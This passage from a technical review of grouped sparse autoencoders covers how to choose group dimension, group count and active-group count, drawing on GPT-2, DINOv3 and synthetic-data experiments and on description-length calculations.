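Family absorption rises with k in almost every column, probably because each additional active group can take over part of the family's representation. Within each row, where k is constant, wider groups show no consistent advantage. At k = 15, groups of eight do best and groups of four do worst, while at k = 30, absorption rises with b. Much of the apparent benefit of wide groups could therefore come from having fewer active groups.

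Comparing group sizes at equal k isn't perfect either, since wider groups then have more active coordinates and there are fewer groups in total. The scores are also noisy. For groups of six, the standard deviation across training runs reaches 8.3 percentage points. The score for groups of eight jumps from 5.1% to 50.5% when k doubles, which is hard to explain by any smooth effect of sparsity.

At equal k, the first-letter results depend on the score. With 15 active groups, increasing b from 2 to 8 raises mean absorption from 7.7% to 13.2% but lowers full absorption from 17.3% to 10.4%. Wider groups leave fewer words on which every main coordinate is inactive, but more of the letter's representation lies outside those coordinates. Spreading a letter over several arbitrary axes of one group would have this effect.

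Another test in the sweep gives some support to intermediate sizes. Dalili and Mahdavi selected the groups that best detected each family, then trained a classifier to identify the member (such as the specific weekday) from at most 24 of those groups' coordinates. With 120 active coordinates, the classifier was 92.4% accurate for b = 2, 95.7% for both b = 4 and b = 6, and 91.4% for b = 8. The standard deviation for groups of six was 0.6 points, so the differences are probably real for these dictionaries. However, k again fell from 60 to 15 as b rose. With 240 active coordinates, groups of four did best at 90.7%, and the other three sizes scored within a point of one another.

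## Picking the common dimension by description length

Reconstruction error favours either the largest or the smallest available group, and the GPT-2 absorption scores mix the effect of b with the effect of k. Description length can avoid these problems by measuring both error and coordinates in bits, so that a larger group is justified only if its lower error saves more bits than its extra coordinates require. The minimum description length principle holds that the best explanation of some data is the one that lets them be transmitted in the fewest bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied it to ordinary SAEs in 2024, and Fel and colleagues extended it to groups.

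As a way to choose b, their method has four steps:

1. Find out how much error a downstream task tolerates.
2. Train dictionaries over a grid of values of b, G and k.
3. For each dictionary, compute the bits needed to transmit an activation at that error. The bits pay for the list of active groups (the support), their codes, the residual (whatever the reconstruction misses) and a share of the dictionary itself.
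4. Choose the b with the shortest total.

### How much error a task tolerates

Encoding a real-valued vector exactly takes infinitely many bits, so a description length is only meaningful at a stated error. To choose that error for the vision model DINOv3, Fel and colleagues tested how far they could distort its activations before task performance dropped. They rounded each coordinate to the nearest multiple of a step size, at 13 increasingly coarse settings, and fed the rounded activations to linear probes trained on the originals. They measured the distortion by R², the share of the activations' variance that remains after rounding.

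Accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs and labelling the regions of a scene barely dropped until R² fell to about 0.8. Depth estimation needed an R² of about 0.9 to keep 95% of its accuracy. These thresholds correspond to tolerated errors of 20% and 10% of the variance, respectively.

Rounding does relatively little damage, though, because it spreads small errors over all the coordinates. A dictionary's errors fall mainly on the features it represents badly, which may include the one that depth estimation relies on. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) shows that a dictionary trained mainly to avoid errors that change a robot's predicted actions can preserve the model's predictions better than an ordinarily trained one, despite having a lower R². Setting the floor by running the task on the dictionary's own reconstructions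 would be safer.

### The four costs

The first cost is the support, the list of which k of the G groups are active:

$$L_{\text{support}} = \log_2\binom{G}{k}$$

For G = 4,096 and k = 8, this comes to about 81 bits. If b = 3, the dictionary has 12,288 directions and 24 active coordinates. An ordinary SAE with the same budgets needs about 247 bits to specify which 24 of its 12,288 latents are active.

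The second cost is for the codes. Let $p_g$ be the share of inputs on which group g is active, and let $\sigma_{gj}^2$ be the eigenvalues of the covariance of its codes on those inputs. At a tolerated error of δ per coordinate,

$$L_{\text{code}} = \sum_g p_g \sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{1}{2}\left(\log_2\frac{\sigma_{gj}^2}{\delta}\right)_+$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This is the standard result for transmitting a Gaussian variable. A coordinate with 16 times the tolerated variance takes two bits. One with less variance than δ takes none, because replacing it with its average is already accurate enough.

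The residual has the same kind of formula, with $\lambda_a$ as the eigenvalues of its covariance in all d dimensions:

$$L_{\text{residual}} = \sum_{a=1}^{d} \frac{1}{2}\left(\log_2\frac{\lambda_a}{\delta}\right)_+$$

Finally, the receiver needs the dictionary, but only once for all N activations:

$$L_{\text{dictionary}} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{G\,b\,(d-b)}{N}\,\log_2 N$$

Specifying a b-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space takes b(d − b) numbers, and the formula counts ½ log₂ N bits for each.

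Fel and colleagues replace each clipped logarithm with ½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ), so that the best b doesn't jump when a variance crosses δ. For a residual spread evenly over DINOv3's 768 dimensions and exactly at the tolerated error, the smooth formula gives 384 bits instead of the clipped formula's zero. Halving that residual would then save 159 bits, although the floor was supposed to mark the point where further accuracy stops mattering. Larger groups can therefore keep saving bits after the dictionary has reached the floor.

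### Which terms push b up and which push it down

An invented example shows how the terms trade off. It uses the smooth formulas with d = 768, G = 4,096, k = 8, N = 10 million and a tolerated error of 20%. The second column is assumed, as is an even spread of variance within the codes and within the residual. The other columns are in bits and follow from the formulas, apart from small rounding differences in the totals:

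| b | Variance explained | Support | Codes | Residual | Dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 81 | 32 | 694 | 4 | 810 |
| 2 | 58% | 81 | 57 | 627 | 7 | 772 |
| 3 | 62% | 81 | 80 | 590 | 11 | 761 |
| 4 | 64.5% | 81 | 101 | 565 | 15 | 761 |
| 8 | 69% | 81 | 173 | 519 | 29 | 801 |

As b grows, the residual takes fewer bits to encode, but the codes and the dictionary take more. The total is lowest at three or four dimensions, which are nearly tied. The support term is the same in every row because G and k are fixed, so it doesn't affect the best b, although Fel and colleagues call it the most important term.

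The best size depends on N, the number of activations. In the example, reducing N from ten million to one million makes the dictionary add about ten times as many bits per activation, and the best size drops to two. With 100 million activations, it rises to four. The paper doesn't report the N used for its own results.

If the total number of directions and the number of active coordinates are fixed instead, a larger b means fewer groups to choose from and fewer active groups to identify, so the support takes far fewer bits to encode. The number of coordinates to transmit stays the same, but the residual grows because groups are less flexible. The 81 and 247 bits come from this second kind of comparison, whereas the curves that Fel and colleagues plot hold G and k fixed, which gives the b = 1 dictionary fewer total directions and active coordinates than dictionaries with larger b.

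The 247 bits also depend on the support formula's assumption that every set of 24 latents is equally likely. If latents always activated in fixed trios, eight trios at a time, a code that used this grouping would need only 81 bits. Real latents are less regular, but the pieces of a split feature tend to have related activity, which a better code would use. Part of the SAE's disadvantage therefore comes from the choice of code.

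### The DINOv3 sweep

The 288 dictionaries trained on DINOv3 cover group dimensions of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 16 and 32, with 4,096 to 32,768 groups and 8 to 64 active groups. Fel and colleagues computed the description length of each dictionary on final-layer activations.

At the 20% error level, the Grassmannian variant, which keeps the directions in a group perpendicular, gave its shortest descriptions with b between 2 and 4. Moderate groups beat single directions at every G and k. For the vanilla variant, which lacks this constraint, the best b was between 1 and 3, so single directions were best in some settings. Fel and colleagues suggest that its freer decoder can already spread a feature's structure over separate directions. The group lasso variant tolerated the largest groups but left a residual that took more bits to describe. Fel and colleagues report that moderate groups also did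 well at error levels of 10%, 5% and 1%.

The best b fell as the number of groups, G, grew. DINOv3's features don't depend on the dictionary trained on them, so a best b that changes with G can't simply be the dimension of those features. One likely reason for the fall is that a dictionary with many groups can cover a feature with several small ones, as Fel and colleagues note when discussing reconstruction. The shortest description may then split features, which a larger b was meant to prevent. The dictionary term also grows with G, so each extra dimension adds more to the description length.

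Because of the cap of 160,000 directions, the sweep tested only up to four dimensions per group with 32,768 groups, and up to eight with 16,384. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and the grid as coarse, and they consider only the direction of the effect reliable. The sweep is good evidence that groups of moderate size describe DINOv3 more briefly than single directions do under this code, but much weaker evidence that three dimensions are better than two or four.

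Jerpelea and Ananthram also arrived at b = 3 after sweeping many settings on DINOv3 and on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Their result adds only limited support for this choice, since they don't say what made this setting the best. Most features in their dictionaries were still split among several groups, and they had to switch off quite a few groups at once to see a feature's effect.

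### How many dimensions the codes use

Another approach is to give every group more dimensions than it should need and see how many its codes occupy. Fel and colleagues did this with up to 16 dimensions per group, and the average stable rank levelled off near three. In a blog post about the work, they report that the stable rank of a 16-dimensional group rarely exceeds four. They suggest this may be because images are projections of a three-dimensional world, and say they wouldn't call this a final answer.

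The paper takes both the stable rank and the description length as evidence that DINOv3's features have about three dimensions on average. Its other rank estimates fit this less well. For groups of 16, the entropy-based effective rank was about 60 to 66% of the allotted dimensions, or roughly ten, in the vanilla and Grassmannian variants. It was close to three only in the group lasso variant (17%, or 2.7 dimensions).

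A group can easily have a stable rank of three and an effective rank of ten or more. For example, a 16-dimensional group with a third of its variance along one direction and the rest spread evenly over the other 15 has a stable rank of 3 and an effective rank of 11.5. Cutting this group to three dimensions would lose 58% of its variance. The real groups may have a different variance profile, but the average stable rank can't rule this one out.

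The mean stable rank is higher than DINOv3's for MolmoAct2, a robot model that predicts movements from camera images, a written instruction and the robot's state. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers* reports a mean of about 5.3 at one middle layer, with 16-dimensional groups and 32 of them active. These activations come from the model's language backbone, so they are a little closer to a language model's than DINOv3's are, but they mix image patches and robot state with words. The difference from DINOv3 could come from the model, the layer or the training of the dictionary.

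The robot study nevertheless used groups of three for most of its work. In 60 trials, researchers told the robot to pick up one object and edited a few features so that it would fetch another. The robot put the substitute object in the basket in 93.3% of trials when they edited groups, and in 75.0% when they edited SAE latents from a dictionary with the same number of active coordinates. The SAE did better in a different test, where researchers edited image tokens. On new cases, its edits reproduced 97.3% of the effect of replacing the activations, compared with 84.6% for groups. These experiments compare three dimensions with one, so they can't show whether five would have been better than three.

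### What the shortest description can miss

Common features largely determine the total description length. Suppose a weekday feature is active on one token in a thousand, and giving it a second dimension saves ten bits each time. The average saving is 0.01 bits per token, whereas going from b = 1 to b = 2 in the invented example changed the total by 38 bits. A dictionary could therefore represent all the rare circular features badly and still have the shortest description. Average stable rank can miss them too, because a handful of calendar circles barely affects the mean over thousands of groups.

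The code formula also overstates the number of bits needed to encode a circle, because it uses only the covariance and so treats the circle as a filled, two-dimensional cloud. For a circle of radius 1 and a tolerated error of 0.01 per coordinate, the smooth formula gives 5.7 bits. Sending the nearest of 13 evenly spaced points on the circle would be at least as accurate and take only 3.7 bits. A code suited to curved features would need fewer bits for their extra dimensions and could favour a larger b.

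Merging causes error in the other direction. If a group's spare dimensions pick up unrelated features, the residual shrinks and the description may get shorter. None of the four terms depends on whether the features in a group are related. If the description is shortest at b = 3, that could therefore be because the features are three-dimensional, or partly because smaller features share groups.

Data with known features would be a good test of whether the shortest description finds the right dimension. Fel and colleagues have such data, a synthetic mixture of 128 features that each need one, two or three dimensions, but they don't report this test. They report that the vanilla variant recovered the features best with b = 4, one more dimension than the largest feature needs. Their recovery score measures how well the best-matching group reproduces each feature, with no penalty if the group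 also holds other features.

### Carrying the method over to language models

Nobody appears to have published a description-length sweep for a language model. The closest evidence is Dalili and Mahdavi's comparison of group sizes in GPT-2, but they did not compute description lengths.

An error floor for a language model would probably need to be much stricter than DINOv3's. In a comparison on Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi's dictionary explained 98.6% of the variance in the activations but scored 95.1% on next-token prediction, where 100% means no loss. A published SAE explained 96.7% and scored 94.1%. An R² of 0.8, which was enough for classifying photographs, would therefore probably make a model like this much worse at predicting text.

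One of the four terms needs no new measurements. With the budgets from the GPT-2 experiment, 12,288 directions and 120 active coordinates, the support costs are as follows. The last column gives the rise in residual variance that would cancel the saving from the row above, assuming that the rise is the same in every dimension, that the residual is well above the tolerated error and that the codes cost the same:

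| b | Groups G | Active groups k | Support (bits) | Break-even rise in residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,288 | 120 | 969 | – |
| 2 | 6,144 | 60 | 483 | 141% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 30 | 240 | 55% |
| 6 | 2,048 | 20 | 159 | 16% |
| 8 | 1,536 | 15 | 118 | 8% |

Going from single directions to pairs saves enough bits that the residual would have to more than double to cancel the gain, while going from six dimensions to eight is worthwhile only if the residual grows by less than about 8%. Next-token scores fell only slightly as b rose in this experiment, but they don't measure how much the residual grew. Anyone with the trained dictionaries could settle the comparison by measuring the covariances of the codes and the residual on held-out text.

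## Letting the dimension differ between groups

Giving every group the same dimension is a compromise, because the same dictionary has to represent circular features, which need a plane, and many features that need only a line. Groups of different sizes could avoid both splitting the circles and merging the lines, but nobody knows before training which features will need which size. A method therefore has to determine the sizes during training or correct them afterwards.

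### Charging for the dimensions a group uses

Dalili and Mahdavi give every group the same generous b and penalise the dimensions it uses. Let $E_g$ be the part of the encoder that computes group g's code, so that $z_g = xE_g$ whenever the group is active. The product $E_g D_g$ then turns an activation directly into the group's contribution, and its rank is the number of dimensions the group uses. The loss is

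$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{g=1}^{G} \lVert E_g D_g \rVert_*$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The nuclear norm, written with a star, is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks its input along separate directions. Rotating the axes inside a group doesn't change the product, so it doesn't change the penalty either.

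A single direction shows how the penalty removes dimensions. Suppose the group passes on a fraction s of the signal along that direction, and the signal has mean square v, counting zero for inputs on which the group is inactive. The loss is v(1 − s)² + λs, which is lowest at

$$s = \max\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2v},\, 0\right)$$

The penalty removes directions with v below λ/2 and weakens the rest. Because v is an average over all inputs, the penalty affects rare features most. With λ = 0.01, a direction with mean square 1 when present keeps 95% of its strength if it occurs on a tenth of inputs, but vanishes if it occurs on one input in 200.

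The penalty is closely related to weight decay, the common practice of penalising squared weights:

$$\lVert W \rVert_* = \min_{ED = W} \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert E \rVert_F^2 + \lVert D \rVert_F^2\right)$$

If s = 0.9, for example, the encoder and decoder weights for that direction must multiply to 0.9. Half the sum of their squares then has a minimum of 0.9, reached when both are about 0.95. Weight decay on a group's encoder and decoder therefore penalises rank, as long as both can change length freely. In their experiments, Dalili and Mahdavi fix the decoder directions at unit length, which breaks the equivalence. Weight decay could then act only on the encoder, and its effect weakens as a weight approaches zero, so it would shrink weak directions without removing them. They penalise the nuclear norm directly and use no weight decay.

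### What the recovery theorem covers

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, with an added nuclear norm penalty, the best dictionary puts a single feature in one group. The proof assumes that the feature is spread evenly over a sphere of radius t in $d_i$ dimensions, with $d_i$ at least 2, and that the penalty weight λ lies between 0 and $t^2/d_i$. The group then projects onto exactly the feature's subspace and scales the result by $1 - \lambda d_i / (2t^2)$.

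A circle of radius 1 with λ = 0.1 shows why one group is best. One group can reach a loss of 0.19, while two groups that each take two opposite quarters of the circle can't get below 0.33. Each half still varies in both dimensions of the plane, so both groups incur the penalty for two directions. Without the penalty, both arrangements reconstruct the circle perfectly, and training doesn't favor one group over two.

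The theorem describes the best possible dictionary, which training may not find, and it doesn't cover selecting the right groups when several features overlap. Experiments with one feature agree with the theorem. When the data contained only a circle, a sphere or a helix, one group of four reached the correct effective rank.

With several features, the penalty does not discourage merging them into one group. For two lines in perpendicular directions, the penalty is the sum of their two singular values whether or not they share a group.

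### Features of one to eight dimensions

A test with many features shows how far the penalty gets in practice. Dalili and Mahdavi generated activations from 128 features of one to eight dimensions, eight at a time, and trained 128 groups of ten directions with eight active. They measured effective rank as the smallest number of singular values of $E_g D_g$ whose squares make up 90% of the total:

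| | Rank for one-dimensional features | Rank for eight-dimensional features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the penalty | 7.1 | 8.1 | 98.3% |
| With the penalty | 4.2 | 7.9 | 97.2% |

Without the penalty, the rank differs by only 1.0 between a line and an eight-dimensional feature. The penalty increases the difference to 3.7, but a line's group still uses about three dimensions too many. Some of these extra dimensions may hold pieces of other features, since a direction survives whenever it collects enough variance, whatever the source. A rank of four is therefore not evidence of a four-dimensional feature.

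A stronger penalty would remove more of the excess but leave more variance unexplained. The penalty used here already raised the unexplained variance from 1.7% to 2.8%. It also weakens features with more dimensions the most, because each of their dimensions has a smaller share of the variance. By the formula for a single feature with t = 1 and λ = 0.1, a one-dimensional feature keeps 95% of its strength and an eight-dimensional feature keeps only 60%.

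### A fixed mix of sizes

Jerpelea and Ananthram tried deciding the sizes in advance. For their synthetic mixture of 64 lines and 64 curved features, they trained a dictionary of 128 one-dimensional, 38 two-dimensional and 90 three-dimensional groups. That is two small groups for every line and two larger ones for every curved feature, so each feature could have found a suitable place. They tried four rules for selecting the active groups, and all four failed:

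- Selection by code length favoured the three-dimensional groups. Most lines ended up in them, and recovery of the curved features collapsed.
- Dividing each length by √b had the opposite effect and favoured the one-dimensional groups.
- Subtracting λb from each length, with an adjustable λ, failed in a similar way.
- Replacing the contest with a threshold (a JumpReLU, which passes values above a cut-off unchanged) and a penalty on the number of active groups also failed.

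A short calculation accounts for the first two results. Suppose that interference from other features adds random noise with standard deviation 1 to every coordinate of a code, and that each group's directions are perpendicular and of unit length. The average code lengths are then:

| | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.80 | 1.25 | 1.60 |
| Line of strength 3 | 3.00 | 3.17 | 3.33 |
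| Line of strength 3, length divided by √b | 3.00 | 2.24 | 1.92 |

A three-dimensional group that contains the line always has a code at least as long as that of a one-dimensional group pointing along it, because extra coordinates cannot shorten a code. Without a correction, the larger group always beats the smaller one when the two compete to represent the line.

Dividing by √b nearly equalises the noise, at 0.80, 0.89 and 0.92, but it also shrinks the signal. Suppose two one-dimensional groups lie along the axes of a circle's plane. At any point on the circle, the larger coordinate is at least 1/√2 of the full length, so after the division one of the two small groups always scores at least as high as the two-dimensional group, and the circle is split between them. For any b, a group's score after the division never exceeds the highest score among b perpendicular single directions that span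 its subspace.

### Gentler corrections, and why they may not be enough

Subtracting λb can work when all features have the same strength. At strength 3, any λ between about 0.17 and 0.3 assigns the line to a one-dimensional group and the circle to a two-dimensional one. But a line of strength 1 needs a λ above 0.38, because noise makes up more of its code length. A λ that large splits the circle of strength 3.

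The prior that Fel and colleagues use penalizes larger groups more for being active, which suggests a better score. The model's objective adds this penalty to half the squared error. Activating a group on its own reduces that error term by half the group's squared code length, so the penalty should be subtracted from half the squared length, not from the length itself. Each spare dimension then adds ½ to the score on average, whatever the signal strength, so a fixed penalty slightly above ½ per dimension would work for both weak and strong lines. Fel and colleagues train only groups of equal size, for which the correction doesn't change the ranking.

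The group lasso, which Yuan and Lin introduced for regression in 2006, accounts for group size by multiplying each group's penalty by √b. In a dictionary, this would raise the group's threshold from θ to θ√b, which grows with b at roughly the same rate as the length of pure noise. Unlike division, a threshold subtracts the same amount from every code that passes it. With θ = 0.5 and b = 3, a code loses 0.87 whether its length is 3 or 30, while dividing by √3 always removes 42%. Groups also don't compete, because each has to pass only its own threshold. Fel and colleagues train group lasso dictionaries that learn a separate threshold for every group, so in principle they could adapt to mixed sizes without preset weights.

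But Jerpelea and Ananthram's fourth rule also used thresholds, and it failed too. They blame the order in which training proceeds. Once a feature has settled in a group during the first passes through the data, moving it to a better one raises the loss for a long time, so gradient descent doesn't move it. They calculated that the mixed dictionary would reach a lower loss than an ordinary one if every feature were in the right group, so the problem is getting features into the right groups. They suggest intervening during training, similar to another rule in their paper that stops overlapping groups from being active together, but they haven't tested this on mixed sizes. Better size corrections might still help in the first passes, before features settle.

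### Learning which directions belong together

Training could also start from single directions and learn how to group them. Joshua Engels, who led the study of the calendar circles, describes several attempts at this in *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, which covers a few months' work with Logan Riggs and Jannik Brinkmann.

The first experiments used fixed pairs of latents and a group lasso penalty. On synthetic data with 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions, both members of a pair ended up in the plane of the same circle, but they were often copies of one direction. Copying lowers the penalty because splitting a coefficient of 1 into two of 0.5 reduces the pair's joint length from 1 to 0.71. Adding a penalty on overlap within a pair fixed this. Several pairs still covered each plane, partly because non-negative activations need four directions to reach every point of a circle.

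On GPT-2, the latents in many pairs tended to be active together, but representing the weekday and month planes still took many latents. Of the 25 latents most involved in representing the months, about half were paired with another of the 25.

Engels has three objections to fixed groups. Some features need more than two dimensions, and most may need only one. A latent for Monday might belong in several groups, since the weekdays have structure beyond the circle. And if two related latents start in different groups, nothing in training pushes them together. To test this, Engels took latents trained on synthetic data, shuffled them among the groups and resumed training, which failed to sort them into the correct groups. Putting two related latents in the same group would lower the penalty, but only a complete swap lowers it, and gradient descent moves in small steps. Jerpelea and Ananthram's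 features may have been stuck in the wrong groups for much the same reason.

The team considered three main ways around this:

- Reassign latents every so often according to Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of inputs on which both latents are active by the number on which at least one is. They never tried it.
- Put the latents in a fixed order and treat any unbroken run of active ones as a group. If latents 4, 5, 6 and 9 are active, the groups are {4, 5, 6} and {9}, so sizes can vary from input to input. Engels thinks Brinkmann tried this and didn't find it promising.
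- Give each latent a position in a separate one- or two-dimensional "group space", and let training pull latents that belong together close to each other while pushing the rest apart.

Engels tested the group space only on a table of positions, without a dictionary. The loss pushed members of a true pair to within 0.1 of each other and all other items to at least 1 apart. This worked when only one pair was present at a time. When each pair occurred independently with probability 0.1, the true pairs still formed, but chance co-occurrences pulled unrelated pairs towards each other and bent the arrangement into a ring. Features in real text co-occur constantly, often for reasons other than chance, so this problem would be harder for a dictionary.

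These failures don't rule out learned groups. Rosenblum and colleagues' dictionary-learning method alternates between regrouping directions and refitting them, much like the reassignment that Engels's team didn't try. It still needs a maximum group size, however. Huang and Hahn also obtain subspaces of unequal size, but far too few for a sparse dictionary.

Non-negative activations may also have caused some of the trouble. Fel and colleagues modified SMixAE, another recent dictionary with multi-dimensional units, to allow negative codes and select whole groups by length. On synthetic data, this raised the share of each feature's variance recovered by its best-matching unit from 0.71 to about 0.85. Top-k selection worked especially badly for Engels's team, but it works well in later dictionaries that allow negative codes.

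A newer design, *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026), ties annotated regions of images to particular groups during training, because a group with enough room for a whole concept may not learn to represent one. In selected examples from dictionaries of 75 groups, three comparison methods produced groups that mixed unrelated regions. Labels could make it easier to measure how many dimensions a known object needs, but they can't help with features nobody has thought to annotate.

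### Trimming after training

The remaining option is to train every group with more directions than it should need, say b = 16, and remove the surplus afterwards. It needs no new loss or selection rule:

1. Collect each group's contributions $z_g D_g$ on held-out inputs for which the group is active.
2. Run a principal component analysis on them without subtracting the mean, because the group's subspace has to pass through the origin.
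3. Keep the leading components and project the group's contribution onto them.

If $p_g$ is the share of inputs on which group g is active and $\mu_{gj}$ is the mean square of its contributions along component j, keeping $r_g$ components raises the squared error by roughly

$$\sum_g p_g \sum_{j > r_g} \mu_{gj}$$

The estimate leaves out interactions between groups, but it shows that the cut-off involves a choice. For a fixed total number of directions, minimising total error removes directions mostly from rare groups, whereas keeping, say, 95% of each group's own variance treats rare and common features alike. The second rule is safer for finding unusual features.

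The curve-orientation group in InceptionV1, trained with 16 directions, is a good candidate for trimming. Its first four harmonics account for 96% of the variance in its response to rotated curves, and if each harmonic occupies one plane, eight directions are enough to represent all four. Other groups may need more of their directions, and cutting the 16-dimensional groups in DINOv3 to three dimensions, their mean stable rank, could discard much of their variance.

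Starting with a large b also allows fewer groups for the same total number of directions. A dictionary with 4,096 groups needs 65,536 directions at b = 16, compared with 12,288 at b = 3.

Trimming can't separate unrelated features that were merged into one group. If the features have similar variance, they all look worth keeping. If one is common and the others are rare, trimming may delete the rare ones, and no other group will represent them because this group already did so during training.

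Trimming also cannot repair a feature split between two groups, as with the rolled-up sheet. It leaves two smaller groups that look tidier, each still holding half of the feature. Discarding directions frees memory, but it doesn't produce new groups unless training continues.

Trimming also complicates selection, because it leaves groups of different sizes. In the noise calculation, an irrelevant 16-dimensional group has an average code length of about 3.9, compared with 0.8 for one cut to a single direction. If the encoder ranks groups by their trimmed codes, heavily trimmed groups will fall below groups they used to outrank. The simplest fix is to select groups by their original 16-dimensional codes and trim only their contributions, but this doesn't make the encoder any smaller.

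A trimmed dictionary could also be the starting point for another round of training with mixed group sizes. Most features would already be in groups of about the right size, which might avoid the early competition that made Jerpelea and Ananthram's mixed dictionary fail. Any features that merged in the first round would still be merged at the start of the second.

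## Choosing the number of groups and how many are active

With the group dimension b settled, the group count G and the number of active groups k remain.

If there are fewer groups than features, some features can't have a group of their own. The dictionary either leaves them out, which adds to the reconstruction error, or puts several into one group. The second seems to have happened in a DINOv3 experiment in *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*. The dictionaries were trained with object labels, and all had 3,072 directions and 48 active coordinates. With 1,024 groups of three, the group chosen for each kind of object reproduced 30% of the difference between the object's activations and those of its surroundings. With 192 groups of 16, it reproduced 37%, but group strength became a worse guide to which image patches contained the object, and average precision fell from 63% to 47%. Groups that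 respond to several features could explain this drop, but the number of active groups, k, also fell from 16 to 3, and the experiment had only one training run per setting.

If there are more groups than features, several groups can learn the same feature. In *Negative Results on Group SAEs*, Engels gives the extreme case of a language model's embedding layer. The layer stores one vector per token, so a dictionary with one latent per token reconstructs it perfectly with k = 1. "Monday" and "Tuesday" then have separate latents, and nothing in the dictionary shows that they lie on the same circle.

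If an input contains more features than k, the number of active groups, the dictionary has to drop some of them or merge features that tend to occur together. If it contains fewer, top-k selection still activates k groups, and the spare groups represent extra pieces of features that are already represented.

### Sixteen hundred circles

Engels's synthetic data with 1,600 circles in 200 dimensions was also used to test for duplication. Each circle (strictly, an ellipse) lay in its own randomly chosen plane and was present with probability 1/100, so a typical data point was the sum of 16 points, each on a different circle.

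Engels first trained two ordinary SAEs, one with eight latents per circle and one with 16, though four would have been enough. Both SAEs found the circles, and their latents lay almost exactly in the right planes. The larger SAE had about twice as many latents in each plane. With no more circles to find, its extra latents divided the same circles more finely.

Engels's paired latents were also duplicated, with several pairs in each plane. Non-negative coefficients require two pairs per circle, but most newer grouped dictionaries allow negative codes and need only one pair, so the test probably overstates how much duplication they would show.

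### Counting the groups a feature needs

Jerpelea and Ananthram found duplication in a dictionary that does allow negative codes. They measured it by counting how many groups they had to combine to reproduce more than 80% of a feature's variation (R² > 0.8). A count of one means a single group holds the feature, and a higher count means the feature has split across groups. They stopped at eight groups and treated any feature that needed more as not recovered.

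With a dictionary of 256 groups of three and k = 4, each feature in their synthetic data (128 features, four per sample) needed one group, two groups or more than eight. Every feature needed only one group in at least one of ten training runs, so no feature inherently required more than one.

Changing the number of groups, G, did not prevent features from splitting, which happened with 128, 256 and 512 groups. The result for 128 is the most surprising because there is exactly one group per feature, so if one feature takes two groups, another must share a group or go without.

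Recovery got much worse as k rose from 4 to 6 to 8, and at k = 8 every feature was split across several groups. This may be because Jerpelea and Ananthram used the Grassmannian variant, in which an active group always contributes the activation's projection onto its subspace. If four groups reproduced the four features exactly, the other four would only add error. Training can avoid that error by dividing each feature between two nearly perpendicular groups, so that all eight contributions add up to the right total.

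The amount of splitting may also depend on the variant. *Guided Group Featurizers* reports tests on a reconstruction of the same kind of data, with 256 groups of four directions and about four of the groups active. The best-matching group reproduced 96.8% of a feature's variation on average in the vanilla variant, compared with 93.3% for group lasso and 86.8% for the Grassmannian variant. Fel and colleagues report 93% to 97% for all three on their own version. Jerpelea and Ananthram's average was 77%, so their sweeps may describe an unusually difficult case.

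The same tests provide evidence that splitting happens because training fails, not because it lowers the reconstruction loss. When a vanilla dictionary was also trained to match the true contribution of every feature, it put each of the 128 features in its own group, with R² above 0.90 for all of them. It explained 97.96% of the variance in the activations, compared with 97.37% for the vanilla dictionary trained without this help. A solution with one group per feature therefore exists and reconstructs slightly better, but ordinary training doesn't reach it.

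### How two groups come to share a feature

Jerpelea and Ananthram followed 83 pairs of groups that ended up sharing a feature. Both members of a pair began to specialise in the feature at about the same time, around the third pass through the data. Their subspaces first became more similar, reaching about twice the overlap expected by chance, and then moved apart until they were almost perpendicular.

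The authors suggest that both groups first learn the directions in which the feature varies most, which makes them similar. By that point, each is active mainly when the feature is present. Each group learns only from the samples on which it is active, so training reinforces any difference between them. Once the two groups cover different parts of the feature, removing either would raise the error, so the gradient does not favor removing either.

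The authors acknowledge that this account leaves a puzzle. Two perpendicular pieces reconstruct a feature best when both are active, but with four features and four slots, using two slots for one feature leaves another without any. The paired groups were active together more often than chance would predict, but not very often. The authors also tested whether two standard training techniques, an auxiliary loss that revives unused groups and a schedule that changes k gradually, might cause splitting. Neither made much difference.

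If the account is right, it explains why reducing G doesn't prevent splitting. The two groups become fitted to the feature in the first few passes, before the other features have groups, so a shortage of groups arises too late to separate them.

### Making overlapping groups compete

Jerpelea and Ananthram's remedy, Tournament Top-K, changes how the dictionary selects active groups. For each sample, it works as follows:

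1. Rank the groups by the length of their codes and accept the longest.
2. Go down the ranking. If a group's overlap with an accepted group exceeds 0.1, skip it and record a win for the accepted group. Otherwise accept it.
3. Stop when k groups have been accepted.

If the overlap between two groups ever exceeds 0.5, the group with more wins keeps the feature permanently. It then excludes the other group whenever the two compete, even if the other has the longer code. The overlap measure counts only the directions the groups use.

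The lower threshold prevents two groups that share a feature from being active at the same time. Since neither can supply the part the other is missing, both learn to reconstruct the whole feature, and their subspaces converge. Their overlap eventually exceeds 0.5, which doesn't happen under ordinary training, and the losing group can then learn something else. Two groups that overlap only by accident drift towards different features until they no longer overlap.

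A single threshold would not work because, early in training, pairs that will split a feature look much like pairs that will separate naturally. The authors report that the 0.1 threshold catches true splits only about a third of the time, so they make decisions based on it reversible. They also wait about 16 passes before starting the contests to let the groups specialise.

On the version of the data where some features tend to occur together, the rule raised the share of well-recovered features from 0.77 to 0.90. No change to G improved this share as much, but Jerpelea and Ananthram report the result only for synthetic data.

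In a real model, two distinct features might overlap by more than 0.1, and the rule would then stop them from being active together. Dalili and Mahdavi's measurements on GPT-2 suggest that such permanent exclusions would be rare, although their measure of overlap differs from the one in the tournament. They compared the 500 most active groups with one another, in a dictionary of 2,048 groups of six. For each pair, they took the largest cosine between any direction in one group and any direction in the other. The median was 0.13, and only 0.16% of pairs, about 200 out of 125,000, exceeded 0.5. These measurements do not show that the GPT-2 features are unsplit, because the two halves of a split feature also end up nearly perpendicular.

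### When added capacity goes to features already found

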